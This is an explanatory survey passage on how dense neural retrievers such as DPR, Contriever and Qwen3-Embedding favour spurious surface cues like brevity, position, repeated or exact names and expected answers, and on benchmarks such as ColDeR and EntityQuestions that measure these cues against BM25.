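# Robustness of neural retrieval to spurious surface cues in question answering

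## How a dense retriever finds passages, and what makes a cue spurious

Open-domain question answering means answering a question from a large collection of documents without being told which one contains the answer. Most systems work in two stages. A retriever selects a few passages from the collection, and a reader uses them to answer the question. In many current systems the retriever is a dense retriever, a neural model that turns questions and passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. Dense retrievers are better than older word-matching methods at finding relevant passages that share few words with the question. But they also give some passages high scores for reasons that have little to do with the answer, such as being short or repeating a name. Research on retrieval robustness is about how often this happens,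 what causes it, and whether correcting it leads to more correct answers.

### The retriever and the reader

*Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) traces open-domain question answering to a 1999 track of the Text REtrieval Conference, in which systems searched a collection of news articles for snippets containing the answer. Early systems analysed the question, searched for documents and extracted an answer, often with hand-written linguistic rules. Neural reading models later took over the extraction, and the standard design became a retriever and a reader.

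The two stages exist mainly because a model that compares every word of the question with every word of a passage is accurate but far too slow to run on a whole collection. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, introduced DPR, a retriever on which much later work builds. They cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. DPR scores the question against all of these passages and sends at most 100 of them to the reader. For one of the paper's example questions, "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", DPR returned a passage from the article "Irish Sea" about traffic between Great Britain and Ireland and the channels that link the sea to the Atlantic.

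The reader in that system is a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. It gives each retrieved passage a selection score, and gives each word in the passage a probability of being the start or the end of the answer. The system then outputs the best span from the passage with the highest selection score. Here that span should be "Irish Sea". Because this reader only copies text, it cannot answer correctly unless a retrieved passage contains the answer. Today the reader is usually a large language model that writes the answer itself, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such a reader can sometimes answer correctly from what it learned in training, even when retrieval fails.

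### Word matching with BM25

The standard word-matching method is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and which *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) still describes as the dominant ranking function of its type. It adds up a contribution from each question word that occurs in the passage. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, give the usual form:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t\in q}w(t)\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,n(t)}{n(t)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,L/A\right)}$$

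The sum runs over the words *t* of the question *q*. *n(t)* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *A* is the average passage length in the collection. The weight *w(t)* is the word's inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for rare words. In a collection the size of DPR's, a word found in 100 passages has an IDF of about 12, and a word found in a million has an IDF of about 3. The constant *k*₁ limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. Karpukhin and colleagues set it to 0.9. With that value, a second occurrence of a word in a passage of average length raises the word's contribution by 31%, and no number of repetitions can raise it by more than 90%. The constant *b* sets how much the formula discounts long passages.

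BM25 needs no training and is fast because a prebuilt index lists which passages contain each word. It does poorly when the question and the passage use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer says "villain". For the question about England and Ireland, BM25's top passage was about the governing body British Cycling, and it contained both place names several times but had nothing to do with the sea.

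### Two encoders and a dot product

DPR replaces the word counts with two separate BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages. Each produces a vector of 768 numbers. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

This dual-encoder design lets the system compute all 21 million passage vectors once, before it receives any questions. To find passages for a question, it then only has to encode the question and search for the nearest stored vectors, which DPR did for 995 questions per second on one server. However, the passage encoder must compress each passage without access to the question. A cross-encoder avoids this limitation by processing the question and passage together, but it must run again for every pair. Systems therefore mostly use cross-encoders to reorder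 a short list of passages that a faster method has already found.

### How researchers score retrieval and answers

Three measures appear throughout the literature. Recall@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the top *k* passages contains the answer; Karpukhin and colleagues call it top-k accuracy. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. If that passage ranks first for one question, fourth for another and outside the top ten for a third, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. Exact match, which applies to the reader, is the share of questions for which the final answer equals one of the accepted answers, after small adjustments for things like punctuation.

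On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, DPR reached a Recall@20 of 78.4%, compared with 59.1% for BM25. With the same type of reader, exact match was 41.5% for DPR and 32.6% for BM25.

Recall@k is a loose measure because it usually counts a passage as correct if the answer string appears in it. For the question about England and Ireland, a passage on a storm in the Irish Sea would count even if it didn't say where the sea was, while a passage that gave the right answer under a different name would not. MRR on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions from the search engine Bing, relies on human labels instead. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) note in *RocketQA* that each question there has only 1.1 labelled passages on average, so a retriever can lose credit for ranking a good but unlabelled passage first.

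### The contrastive loss

DPR learns from questions that each come with one positive passage, which answers the question, and several negative passages, which are assumed not to. Its training objective is a contrastive loss, which falls as the positive's score rises relative to the negatives' scores:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

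Suppose the positive passage scores 12 and two randomly chosen negatives score 4 each. Then e¹² is about 162,755 and e⁴ is about 54.6, so the fraction is 162,755 / 162,864, or 0.9993, and the loss is about 0.0007. A retriever could reach a loss this low by learning only to match the topic. Random negatives for the question about England and Ireland might concern photosynthesis and a French election, and any passage that mentions Ireland would outscore them. The retriever may still be unable to tell a passage that names the sea from one about Irish cycling, but training on such a small loss would barely change its weights.

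Adding a third negative that scores 11, a passage on the right topic but without the answer, raises the loss to 0.31. The gradient with respect to the positive's score, which determines how much each training step changes the model, grows about 400-fold.

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, made the same argument in general form and checked it during training. They found that negatives with near-zero loss had near-zero gradients, while the hardest negatives had gradients orders of magnitude larger.

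### Random, BM25 and mined negatives

Random passages are the negatives that take the least computation to obtain. DPR uses a variant called in-batch negatives, where each question in a training batch of 128 takes the positive passages of the other 127 questions as its negatives. This adds almost no computation, but the negatives are nearly always easy to distinguish from the positive passage. Xiong and colleagues compared such negatives with the 100 wrong passages that the retriever scored highest and found no overlap.

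A hard negative is difficult to reject because it resembles the positive. BM25 can supply hard negatives by retrieving passages that match many of the question's words but do not contain the answer string. Karpukhin and colleagues found that adding one BM25 negative per question to batches of 128 raised Recall@5 on the Natural Questions development set from 55.8% to 65.8%. This also doubled the number of negatives, since every question in the batch shares them, but the larger number explains little of the gain. A smaller batch with 63 negatives, about half of them from BM25, reached 65.0%, compared with 55.8% for 127 in-batch negatives alone.

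Mined negatives come from the dense retriever itself. Xiong and colleagues' method, ANCE, periodically re-encodes the whole collection with the current model and takes negatives from the passages this model ranks highest. On MS MARCO, MRR@10 was 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives, 0.311 with a mix of the two, and 0.330 with ANCE.

A serious drawback of mining is that some of the passages it treats as negatives are relevant. Qu and colleagues manually checked top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and judged about 70% of them to be positive or highly relevant. When they trained on mined negatives without filtering, MRR@10 fell to 0.260, from 0.333 with easy negatives only. It rose to 0.364 when they first used a cross-encoder to remove likely false negatives. It is unclear why unfiltered mining helped ANCE but hurt here, because the two groups used different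 base models, batch sizes and sampling procedures.

The choice of negatives also affects which features the retriever learns. The loss rewards any feature that separates positives from negatives in the training data, even if it has nothing to do with answering the question. With random negatives, the retriever can easily reach a low loss by matching topics and names. This is less reliable with BM25 negatives, because they share the question's words. However, both Xiong and colleagues and Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, warn that relying on BM25's selections can bias the retriever towards word matching. The positives can add to this bias. For three of DPR's five datasets, the positive passage was the highest-ranked BM25 result that contained the answer, so the selection method itself favoured passages that matched the question's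 wording. Later researchers have tried to prevent these shortcuts by deleting the evidence from a positive passage and using what remains as a negative.

### Retrievers in use in 2026

Current retrievers follow DPR's overall design but change most of its components. Many start from a large language model instead of BERT. For example, the Qwen3 Embedding family adapts the Qwen3 language models through further pretraining, fine-tuning on labelled and synthetic data, and model merging (*Yalda-Embedding*, 2026). Google's Gemini Embedding 2, announced in March 2026, places text, images, video and audio in one vector space (Choi and Duerig, *Gemini Embedding 2*, 2026). It accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces vectors of 128 to 3,072 numbers, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* documentation.

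Other designs drop the single vector. Late-interaction retrievers such as ColBERT store a vector for every token and compare questions and passages token by token. Learned sparse retrievers such as SPLADE assign weights to vocabulary words, including related words absent from the passage, so that an ordinary word index can store the result. Using one vector per passage constrains retrieval in some settings. Clavié and colleagues report that on LIMIT, a test designed to expose this constraint, the strongest single-vector models score under 10% on the main measure, while BM25 scores above 95%.

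The training recipe has changed less. The retrieval models in *ModernELECTRA* (2026) still learn from a contrastive loss with in-batch negatives and one mined hard negative per question. The choice of negatives still seems to matter with a stronger base model. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a retriever that collects facts from a long text over several steps. With a Qwen3 base, the retriever scored 0.97 for retrieving the right facts when trained with negatives from the same text, and 0.36 with in-batch negatives. With the much older Contriever, the scores were 0.99 and 0.28.

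### Surface cues and spurious cues

A surface cue is a feature of a text's form or wording that a program could detect without checking whether the text answers the question. Examples are length, the position of a fact in the passage, repetition and exact word match. BM25 relies almost entirely on such cues, but they are written into its formula, so an engineer can adjust them. A dense retriever learns its cues from training data, and nobody can identify them by inspecting the model directly. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) examines several preferences that dense retrievers show, including those for short passages, facts near the beginning and literal matches such as the exact form of a name.

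A surface cue is spurious when it raises a passage's score without making the passage a better answer. The same cue can mislead on one question and be the best evidence available on another. The words "England" and "Ireland" led BM25 to a passage about British Cycling. But on another question from Karpukhin and colleagues, "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", BM25 matched the rare name and found a passage crediting the actor Paul Kaye. DPR returned a biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who once played Thor Heyerdahl. A retriever trained to ignore exact names would do worse on questions like this.

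The usefulness of shared words also depends on how the questions were written. Annotators for the SQuAD dataset wrote their questions while looking at the passage and tended to reuse its words. On SQuAD, BM25 beat DPR on Recall@20, 68.8% to 63.2%, whereas DPR did better on Natural Questions. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that the overlap in wording is one reason, though SQuAD's training data is also narrow, drawn from only about 500 Wikipedia articles. The benchmark *IdioLink* (2026), which tests whether retrievers can match idioms by meaning, includes BM25 as a control to estimate how well word overlap alone works.

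To show that a retriever's preference for short passages, or for passages containing the question's words, is a fault, a comparison must therefore hold fixed how well the passages answer the question, or set the cue against the evidence. Even a clearly spurious cue may do no harm, as when two passages both contain the answer and the retriever prefers the shorter one. The cue does harm when a distractor, a passage on the right topic that lacks the evidence, outranks the passage that has it. The harm is most serious when the evidence passage drops out of the top *k* and never reaches the reader.

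## Tests on pairs of passages that differ in one feature

The most direct test of a cue uses two passages that differ only in that cue. If the retriever consistently scores one higher, the cue is responsible. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so researchers have to build them.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues built the passage pairs in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with annotated facts. Each fact has three parts, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich), and a link to the sentences that support it. A template turns the first two parts into a question, here "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the third part is the answer. The researchers kept only questions for which a single sentence in the article, the evidence sentence, contained both the name in the question and the answer. They could then move or replace this sentence,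 or cut the text around it, and know whether the passage still contained the answer. They released the pairs as a benchmark called ColDeR, with 250 questions for each test.

The tests covered six dense retrievers from 2021 to 2023. Contriever learned from unlabelled text by matching pieces of the same document. The other five (Contriever-MSMARCO, RetroMAE, COCO-DR, Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa) also trained on questions from MS MARCO.

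### How to read the t-statistic

Most of the results are paired t-statistics. For each question, the researchers subtract the score of the control passage from the score of the passage with the cue. If these differences have mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over *n* questions, then

$$t=\frac{m}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A positive *t* means the retriever tends to score the passage with the cue higher. With 250 pairs, a *t* of 1.97 or more in either direction is statistically significant at the 5% level.

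The t-statistic grows with the number of pairs, so on its own it is a poor guide to the strength of a preference. Dividing it by √*n* gives the standardised difference, *m*/*s*, which does not grow with *n*. With 250 pairs, a *t* of 16.62 becomes 1.05, so the average difference in score is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the retriever prefers the passage with the cue in about 85% of pairs. At the significance threshold, a *t* of 1.97 becomes 0.12, which corresponds to about 55% of pairs, so a significant result can still be a weak preference.

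Both numbers measure how consistent a preference is, but not how far the cue would move a passage in a real ranking. A cue that added almost exactly 0.01 to the score every time would produce a very large *t*, even if neighbouring passages in the ranking were usually 0.1 apart.

### Passages with and without the answer

One test checks whether a retriever favors a passage that contains the answer, as it should. The first passage opens with the evidence sentence, which gives the answer. The control opens with another sentence from the same article, one that contains the name in the question but not the answer. The rest of the text is the same in both passages and contains neither the name nor the answer. For "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", the first passage begins by stating that Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse, and the control begins by describing where in Italy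 Leonessa is.

Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa were the most consistent in scoring the passage with the answer higher. The unsupervised Contriever had a negative *t*, so it tended to score the passage without the answer higher. Even among the retrievers that did better, the answer often had a less consistent effect on scores than cues such as brevity. This pair is less tightly controlled than most of the others because the two opening sentences also differ in length, wording and subject matter.

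### Evidence at the start or the end

To test the effect of position, Fayyaz and colleagues changed only the order of the sentences. For "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?", the sentence describing Sung as a South Korean professor comes either before or after a list of other people with a similar name. All six retrievers gave lower scores when the evidence came later. The effect was strongest for Dragon-RoBERTa and Contriever-MSMARCO, and weaker for Dragon+ and RetroMAE.

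Newer models have the same tendency, but mostly on long documents. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten embedding models, including three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, in ten languages. A language model wrote questions about particular spans of a document. The researchers kept a question only if deleting the span made the document less relevant, according to two cross-encoders and a language model. They then grouped the documents by length and divided the questions for each length into 20 groups, according to where in the document the span was. Their sensitivity index is

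$$\text{PSI}=1-\frac{\text{score of the worst group}}{\text{score of the best group}}$$

The score is nDCG@10, which gives a relevant document more credit the higher it ranks in the top ten. An index of 0.34 means the score was 34% lower for the worst position than for the best.

The average index was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for the longest group, up to 2,048 tokens. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B it rose from 0.12 to 0.34. Some models had a much smaller increase, such as inf-retriever-v1 (0.14 to 0.18). Most models did best with early evidence, but NV-Embed-v2 did best with late evidence and had the highest index on the longest documents, 0.81. These tests use different questions for different positions, so some of the variation could come from the questions. Still, the results suggest that position matters less in systems that cut documents into short passages, as DPR does.

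The preference for early evidence seems to come largely from training data. In MS MARCO, which many retrievers train on, the relevant text is usually near the start of the document. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained models with different designs. They trained each model four times on about 41,000 examples, with the evidence always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly. All eight models came to favour whichever position their training data favoured. On a test built from SQuAD, BERT had an index of 0.28 after training on early evidence, 0.53 after training on late evidence and 0.14 after training on the even mix. The even mix also gave BERT its best average retrieval score.

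### Exact names and variants

Wikipedia articles often refer to the same person or place by several names. For the literal-match test, Fayyaz and colleagues replaced every mention of the subject with either its shortest or its longest name. For example, they paired the question "When was Seyhun born?" with one passage that uses the name "Seyhun" and an otherwise identical passage that uses "Houshang Seyhoun".

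All six retrievers preferred the passage with the exact name. The t-statistics ranged from 13.3 for Contriever and COCO-DR to 17.2 for Dragon-RoBERTa, equivalent to standardised differences of 0.84 and 1.09. Dragon+ had a t-statistic of 16.62, the value used in the conversion above. When the question used the long name, the preference for an exact match was even more consistent, with t-statistics between 19 and 22. But a passage with the long name can share several words with such a question, and this repetition may account for part of the preference, so the researchers use the short-name comparison as their main measure.

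They also made comparisons in which the names in both the question and the passage changed. Some of these gave much smaller values, down to 1.75. These comparisons are less informative about ranking, because a retriever only has to order passages for one question at a time.

This preference may not be a fault. If a model has no information that Seyhun and Houshang Seyhoun are the same architect, the passage containing the name used in the question is a reasonable choice.

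There is little evidence on whether newer models depend less on exact words. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) measures how closely changes in retrieval success follow changes in word overlap when searching classical Arabic poetry. Among nine dense encoders, the more accurate ones had retrieval success that followed word overlap less closely on one dataset (rank correlation −0.73), but there was no clear relationship on the other.

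### Short passages and repeated names

In the brevity test, one passage is the evidence sentence alone and the other is the same sentence followed by more of the article. For "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", the short passage says only that it is an episode of *The Simpsons*, and the long one then summarises the plot. Every retriever clearly preferred the short passage. Fayyaz and colleagues think this happens because a single vector represents the whole passage, so unrelated sentences dilute the evidence.

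The preference does no harm in these pairs, but outside them retrievers also seem to favour short passages that lack the evidence. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites 2024 research in which neural retrievers tended to rank very short passages highly. The search was apparently for arguments, but many of these passages contained none, and effectiveness fell sharply.

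The repetition test compares two passages that each add two sentences to the same evidence sentence. Both added sentences repeat the name from the question in one passage, and neither does in the other. For a question about where the politician James Paul Maher was born, the added sentences in the first passage describe "Maher" as a member of Congress. Those in the second describe his apprenticeship as a hatter and a move to Connecticut, but refer to him only as "he". The retrievers tended to score the passage with more mentions of the name higher. Across passages of different lengths, average scores rose with the number of mentions and fell with length.

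In the Maher example, both passages are about the same man, so the repeated name adds no information. This may not be true of every pair, because the researchers required only that the control sentences lack the name and the answer. Some of these sentences may be about something else entirely, and a retriever would be right to score them lower.

In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the four cue tests with 200 pairs each. They mainly studied question rewriting, but first tested the retrievers on the original wording. They replaced the unsupervised Contriever with ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model. The table gives the absolute t-statistic for each cue, averaged over the six retrievers. The value for exact names is calculated from the other three values and the overall average of 8.72. The last column gives each average divided by the square root of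 200.

| Cue | Average absolute *t* | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 15.57 | 1.10 |
| Exact name | 8.86 | 0.63 |
| Early position | 5.28 | 0.37 |
| Repeated name | 5.17 | 0.37 |

Of the 24 combinations of retriever and cue, 21 were significant after correction for multiple tests. COCO-DR had the lowest average over the four cues, 4.09, while Dragon-RoBERTa's was 10.72. Brevity had a much higher value than the other cues. The value for exact names is lower than any of the six in the original study. The reason is unclear, and replacing one retriever doesn't seem to be enough to explain it.

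### Several cues at once

The most widely quoted result from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* comes from a test that combines the cues. One passage, the foil, lacks the answer but has several features that the retrievers favour. It consists of the name from the question, written twice, and one sentence that mentions the name again. The other, the evidence passage, contains four sentences from an unrelated article, then the evidence sentence, then the same four sentences again.

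For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the foil repeats the game's title and adds that its reviews were mixed. In the evidence passage, a statement that Ubisoft published the game appears between two copies of a description of a town in Nigeria. For this test the researchers added ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever from 2025 trained for questions that require reasoning.

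| Retriever | Evidence passage preferred | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | −34.58 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% | −41.49 |
| Contriever-MSMARCO | 0.8% | −42.25 |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% | −36.53 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | −40.94 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% | −32.92 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | −20.96 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | −36.92 |

The foil won more than 90% of the time for every model, and for Contriever and RetroMAE it won in all but one of the 250 pairs. The researchers then added a sentence with a false answer to the foil, so that it named Electronic Arts as the publisher. Five of the six original retrievers preferred this passage in every pair, and Contriever preferred it in 98.8% of them. (The researchers also gave such passages to GPT-4o to see how its answers changed.)

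It is hard to tell how much of this result comes from the cues, because eight of the nine sentences in the evidence passage are about something else. A single vector has to represent the Nigerian town as well as the game, so a retriever with no bias toward short passages or repeated names might still score the foil as closer to the question. Comparing the foil with the evidence sentence in its original article, or putting the foil's sentences between the same unrelated text, would help to separate the effect of the cues from that of the unrelated text.

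The pairs also don't measure how often a retriever faces such a choice. Few real passages repeat a title twice and then say almost nothing, or surround one relevant sentence with two copies of an irrelevant text. In an ordinary search over 105,925 passages from the same source, the six original retrievers had a Recall@10 between 53% and 63%. They still failed often, but far less often than in the combined test.

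Before designing the tests, the same researchers examined 60 retrieval errors with a method that attributes the score to individual words, and noted the apparent causes, sometimes more than one per error. They linked 33 of the errors (55%) to long documents, 19 to a missing answer, 11 to literal matching and 6 to repetition. They linked only 2 to position, even though the paired tests show a clear preference for early evidence. Sixty errors are too few for precise estimates, but they suggest that how consistently a preference appears in constructed pairs does not reliably predict how many errors it causes.

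### Passages that name the expected answer

Length, position and repetition are properties of the text alone. A retriever may also favour a passage because it mentions the answer that the retriever's underlying language model already associates with the question. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, call this search-by-answer bias. Dense retrievers start from language models that have learned many facts in pretraining, so the vector for a question about the citizenship of the Indian politician Mukul Roy may be close to those of texts that mention India, whatever they say about it.

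To measure what a retriever expects, the researchers took its network after retrieval training and attached the original language model's word-prediction layer. They then had it complete a phrase such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and compared the probabilities of the true answer, India, and an alternative of the same type, Bulgaria:

$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

A larger *x* means a stronger expectation of India. This stage involves no passages. The researchers then tested, on two kinds of pair, whether *x* predicts how the retriever scores two one-sentence passages.

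When only the answer changes, the passages are "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". When relation and answer conflict, they are "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". The first of these conflicting passages addresses the question about Roy's citizenship but answers it falsely. The second contains the expected answer, "India", but is about his death, so a retriever that went only by the relation in the question would never choose it.

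The facts came from LAMA, a collection of Wikidata facts for testing language models on factual knowledge. Each retriever was tested on 1,000 examples. In the table, *r* is the correlation between *x* and the difference in retrieval score, and the percentages are the shares of pairs in which the passage with the expected answer scored higher.

| Retriever | Answer changed: *r* | Expected answer preferred | Conflict: *r* | Expected answer preferred |
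|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

All 16 correlations are positive, from 0.21 to 0.52 when only the answer changes and from 0.13 to 0.30 in the conflict pairs. *x* therefore accounts for 4% to 27% of the variation in score differences (the squared correlation) for the first kind of pair and 2% to 9% for the second, so expectation is one influence among several. The pattern also mostly holds within single relations, such as citizenship or place of birth. Among combinations of retriever and relation with at least 30 examples, 84 of 91 correlations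 are positive when only the answer changes, and 75 of 91 are positive in the conflict pairs.

The expectation seems to form during pretraining. When Avigad and colleagues computed *x* from each language model before retrieval training, the correlations were still positive for every retriever, and most of them changed little. The researchers predict that the bias will grow as the underlying models learn more facts. The largest model in the table, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, chose the expected answer most often in both kinds of pair. But the trend is uneven, and the researchers selected the examples separately for each retriever, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. If the trend is real, better base models will not remove this cue and may strengthen it.

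The way the researchers selected examples makes the results harder to interpret. They kept only cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the alternative, which excluded between 16% and 41% of the candidates. A retriever that favors "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" is therefore favoring a true sentence over a false one, which most users would want. The excluded cases, in which the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer, could have helped to separate the effect of probability from the effect of truth.

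The conflict pairs have a different weakness. The researchers picked the alternative relations by hand, and some are close to the one in the question. For example, a sentence giving the location of an organisation's headquarters is decent evidence of which country it belongs to. Results also vary widely between relations. Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the expected answer in none of the pairs about diplomatic relations, 41% of those about place of birth, and all of those about what kind of thing something is. An overall figure like 65% therefore depends heavily on the mix of relations and on the wording of the alternatives.

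Both kinds of pair also consist of single template sentences, and each candidate answer must be a single token, which rules out most full names and titles. Avigad and colleagues caution that the percentages apply only to the examples they selected, not to factual questions in general.

They therefore added a check on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with several correct answers, using passages from a natural collection. For each retriever, they chose questions with one correct answer among the model's five most probable predictions and other correct answers ranked below 20th. They looked at where evidence for each answer appeared in the top 100 passages. Every retriever they evaluated tended to rank evidence for the more probable answer above evidence for the others.

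All the answers are correct, so differences in correctness cannot explain this result. Fame might explain some of it, since a collection probably has more and clearer passages about well-known answers. Either way, a reader that receives only the top few passages is more likely to miss the less familiar answers. The researchers also warn that the bias could favour outdated passages when a fact has changed since pretraining, though they did not test this.

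## Tests on rare names, where exact word match is the right cue

In a question about a little-known person or band, the name is often the only clue to the right passage. Thousands of Wikipedia biographies give a birthplace, but very few mention the Norwegian jazz musician Arve Furset. To find where Furset was born, a retriever has to favour passages with that exact name. Questions like this test whether a retriever relies too little on the exact name. The paired tests checked for too much reliance on it, and in those tests dense retrievers consistently preferred the exact name from the question.

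### EntityQuestions

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, introduced a benchmark of such questions called EntityQuestions. As in the paired tests, they used templates to turn three-part facts into questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". The benchmark covers 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database, with up to 1,000 facts for each. They used only facts matched to a Wikipedia sentence in an earlier dataset, T-REx, so that Wikipedia would contain the answers. They left out relations with few possible answers, such as gender, because these would make the scores less reliable.

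They tested one version of DPR trained on Natural Questions and another trained on four question-answering datasets. On Natural Questions, the first version had a Recall@20 of 80.1%, compared with 64.4% for BM25. On EntityQuestions, BM25 scored much higher. The table gives Recall@20 for nine of the relations and the average over all 24, with X standing for the name.

| Question | DPR (Natural Questions) | DPR (four datasets) | BM25 |
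|---|---|---|---|
| Who is X's child? | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |
| Where was X born? | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
| Who is X married to? | 35.6% | 48.1% | 89.7% |
| Who was X created by? | 54.1% | 57.7% | 72.6% |
| Where is the headquarters of X? | 70.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| What is the capital of X? | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| Who is the author of X? | 75.7% | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| What position does X play? | 75.7% | 71.5% | 74.3% |
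| Which country was X created in? | 21.6% | 28.0% | 21.8% |
| Average of 24 relations | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |

BM25 beat the first version of DPR on 21 of the 24 relations, with the largest gaps on questions about people. DPR's good result on playing positions may be partly due to the scoring, since a biography of the wrong midfielder also contains the answer "midfielder".

When DPR made mistakes, it often retrieved passages about similar names. For the question about Arve Furset, its top three passages included one about Gard Agdi, a figure from Norse legend, and one about a sailor known by the pseudonym Arvid Noe. When asked where the rock band Mason Proper was founded, it returned passages about George Mason, the history of Freemasonry and the surname Mason. For a question about the television series *Veep*, the top two passages were about Beep the Meep, an alien from the *Doctor Who*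 comics.

### Common and rare names

To see whether the problem was worse for obscure names, Sciavolino and colleagues sorted the subjects of the questions into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks to each subject. DPR did well on the most common names, but its accuracy fell quickly as names became rarer. BM25's accuracy depended less on how common the name was. Well-known subjects probably appear in more passages, which would make their questions easier for any retriever. But this does not explain why DPR's accuracy fell faster, because BM25 searched the same passages.

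DPR also generally did better on names that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen names. This left open whether DPR had to learn each name individually or could learn to handle new names in general.

### Retraining each encoder

The researchers tested this by training DPR further on up to 8,000 questions about a single relation. The facts in the training and test sets had no words in common, so every test name was new. They also tried updating only one of the two encoders and training on a different wording from the one in the test ("What is the birthplace of X?" instead of "Where was X born?"). The table gives Recall@20 on the test questions for each relation.

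| Training | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Natural Questions | 25.4% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| Both encoders | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Both encoders, different wording | 74.7% | 79.9% | 76.2% |
| Passage encoder only | 72.8% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| Question encoder only | 45.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| BM25, for comparison | 75.3% | 85.0% | 72.6% |

DPR nearly matched BM25 on two relations and beat it on the third, so it can retrieve the right passage without having seen the name in its training questions. For birthplaces, most of the improvement came from the passage encoder. In a two-dimensional plot of the passage vectors, the passages that answered birthplace questions were close together before the extra training and more spread out afterwards. If the vectors for thousands of biographies are nearly the same, a better question vector can do little to separate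 them. Such plots can distort distances, but this explanation fits the scores in the table.

Training on birthplaces improved DPR's results on birthplace questions but lowered its Recall@20 on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. Its average on EntityQuestions rose only to 56.2%. Mixing Natural Questions into the training data raised the Natural Questions score back to 70.8%, but the score on birthplace questions then reached only 52.0%.

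Training on more relations did not solve the problem either. Sciavolino (2021) trained DPR on seven relations at once in *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, a master's thesis with an earlier version of the dataset. Recall@20 rose from 48.2% to 82.3% on those relations, but only from 59.0% to 65.3% on seven others, still well below BM25's 73.8%.

Training on more varied data was more promising. Sciavolino and colleagues trained a DPR model on 70,000 machine-generated questions from PAQ, which covers a wide range of Wikipedia passages. It scored 59.3% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.1% for a DPR model they trained the same way on Natural Questions. They then kept each passage encoder fixed and trained a separate question encoder for each relation, which raised the scores to 68.4% for the PAQ model and 61.6% for the Natural Questions model.

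### Training a dense retriever to imitate BM25

These results left some doubt about whether a dense retriever could match words as reliably as BM25 across all kinds of question. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) showed in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* that it nearly could. They ran BM25 with 37 million random Wikipedia sentences as queries, taking the top ten passages for each as positives and lower-ranked passages as hard negatives. They then trained a model with DPR's design on these examples, using the usual contrastive loss.

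The researchers combined this imitator with an ordinary DPR by joining their vectors end to end, which is equivalent to adding their scores:

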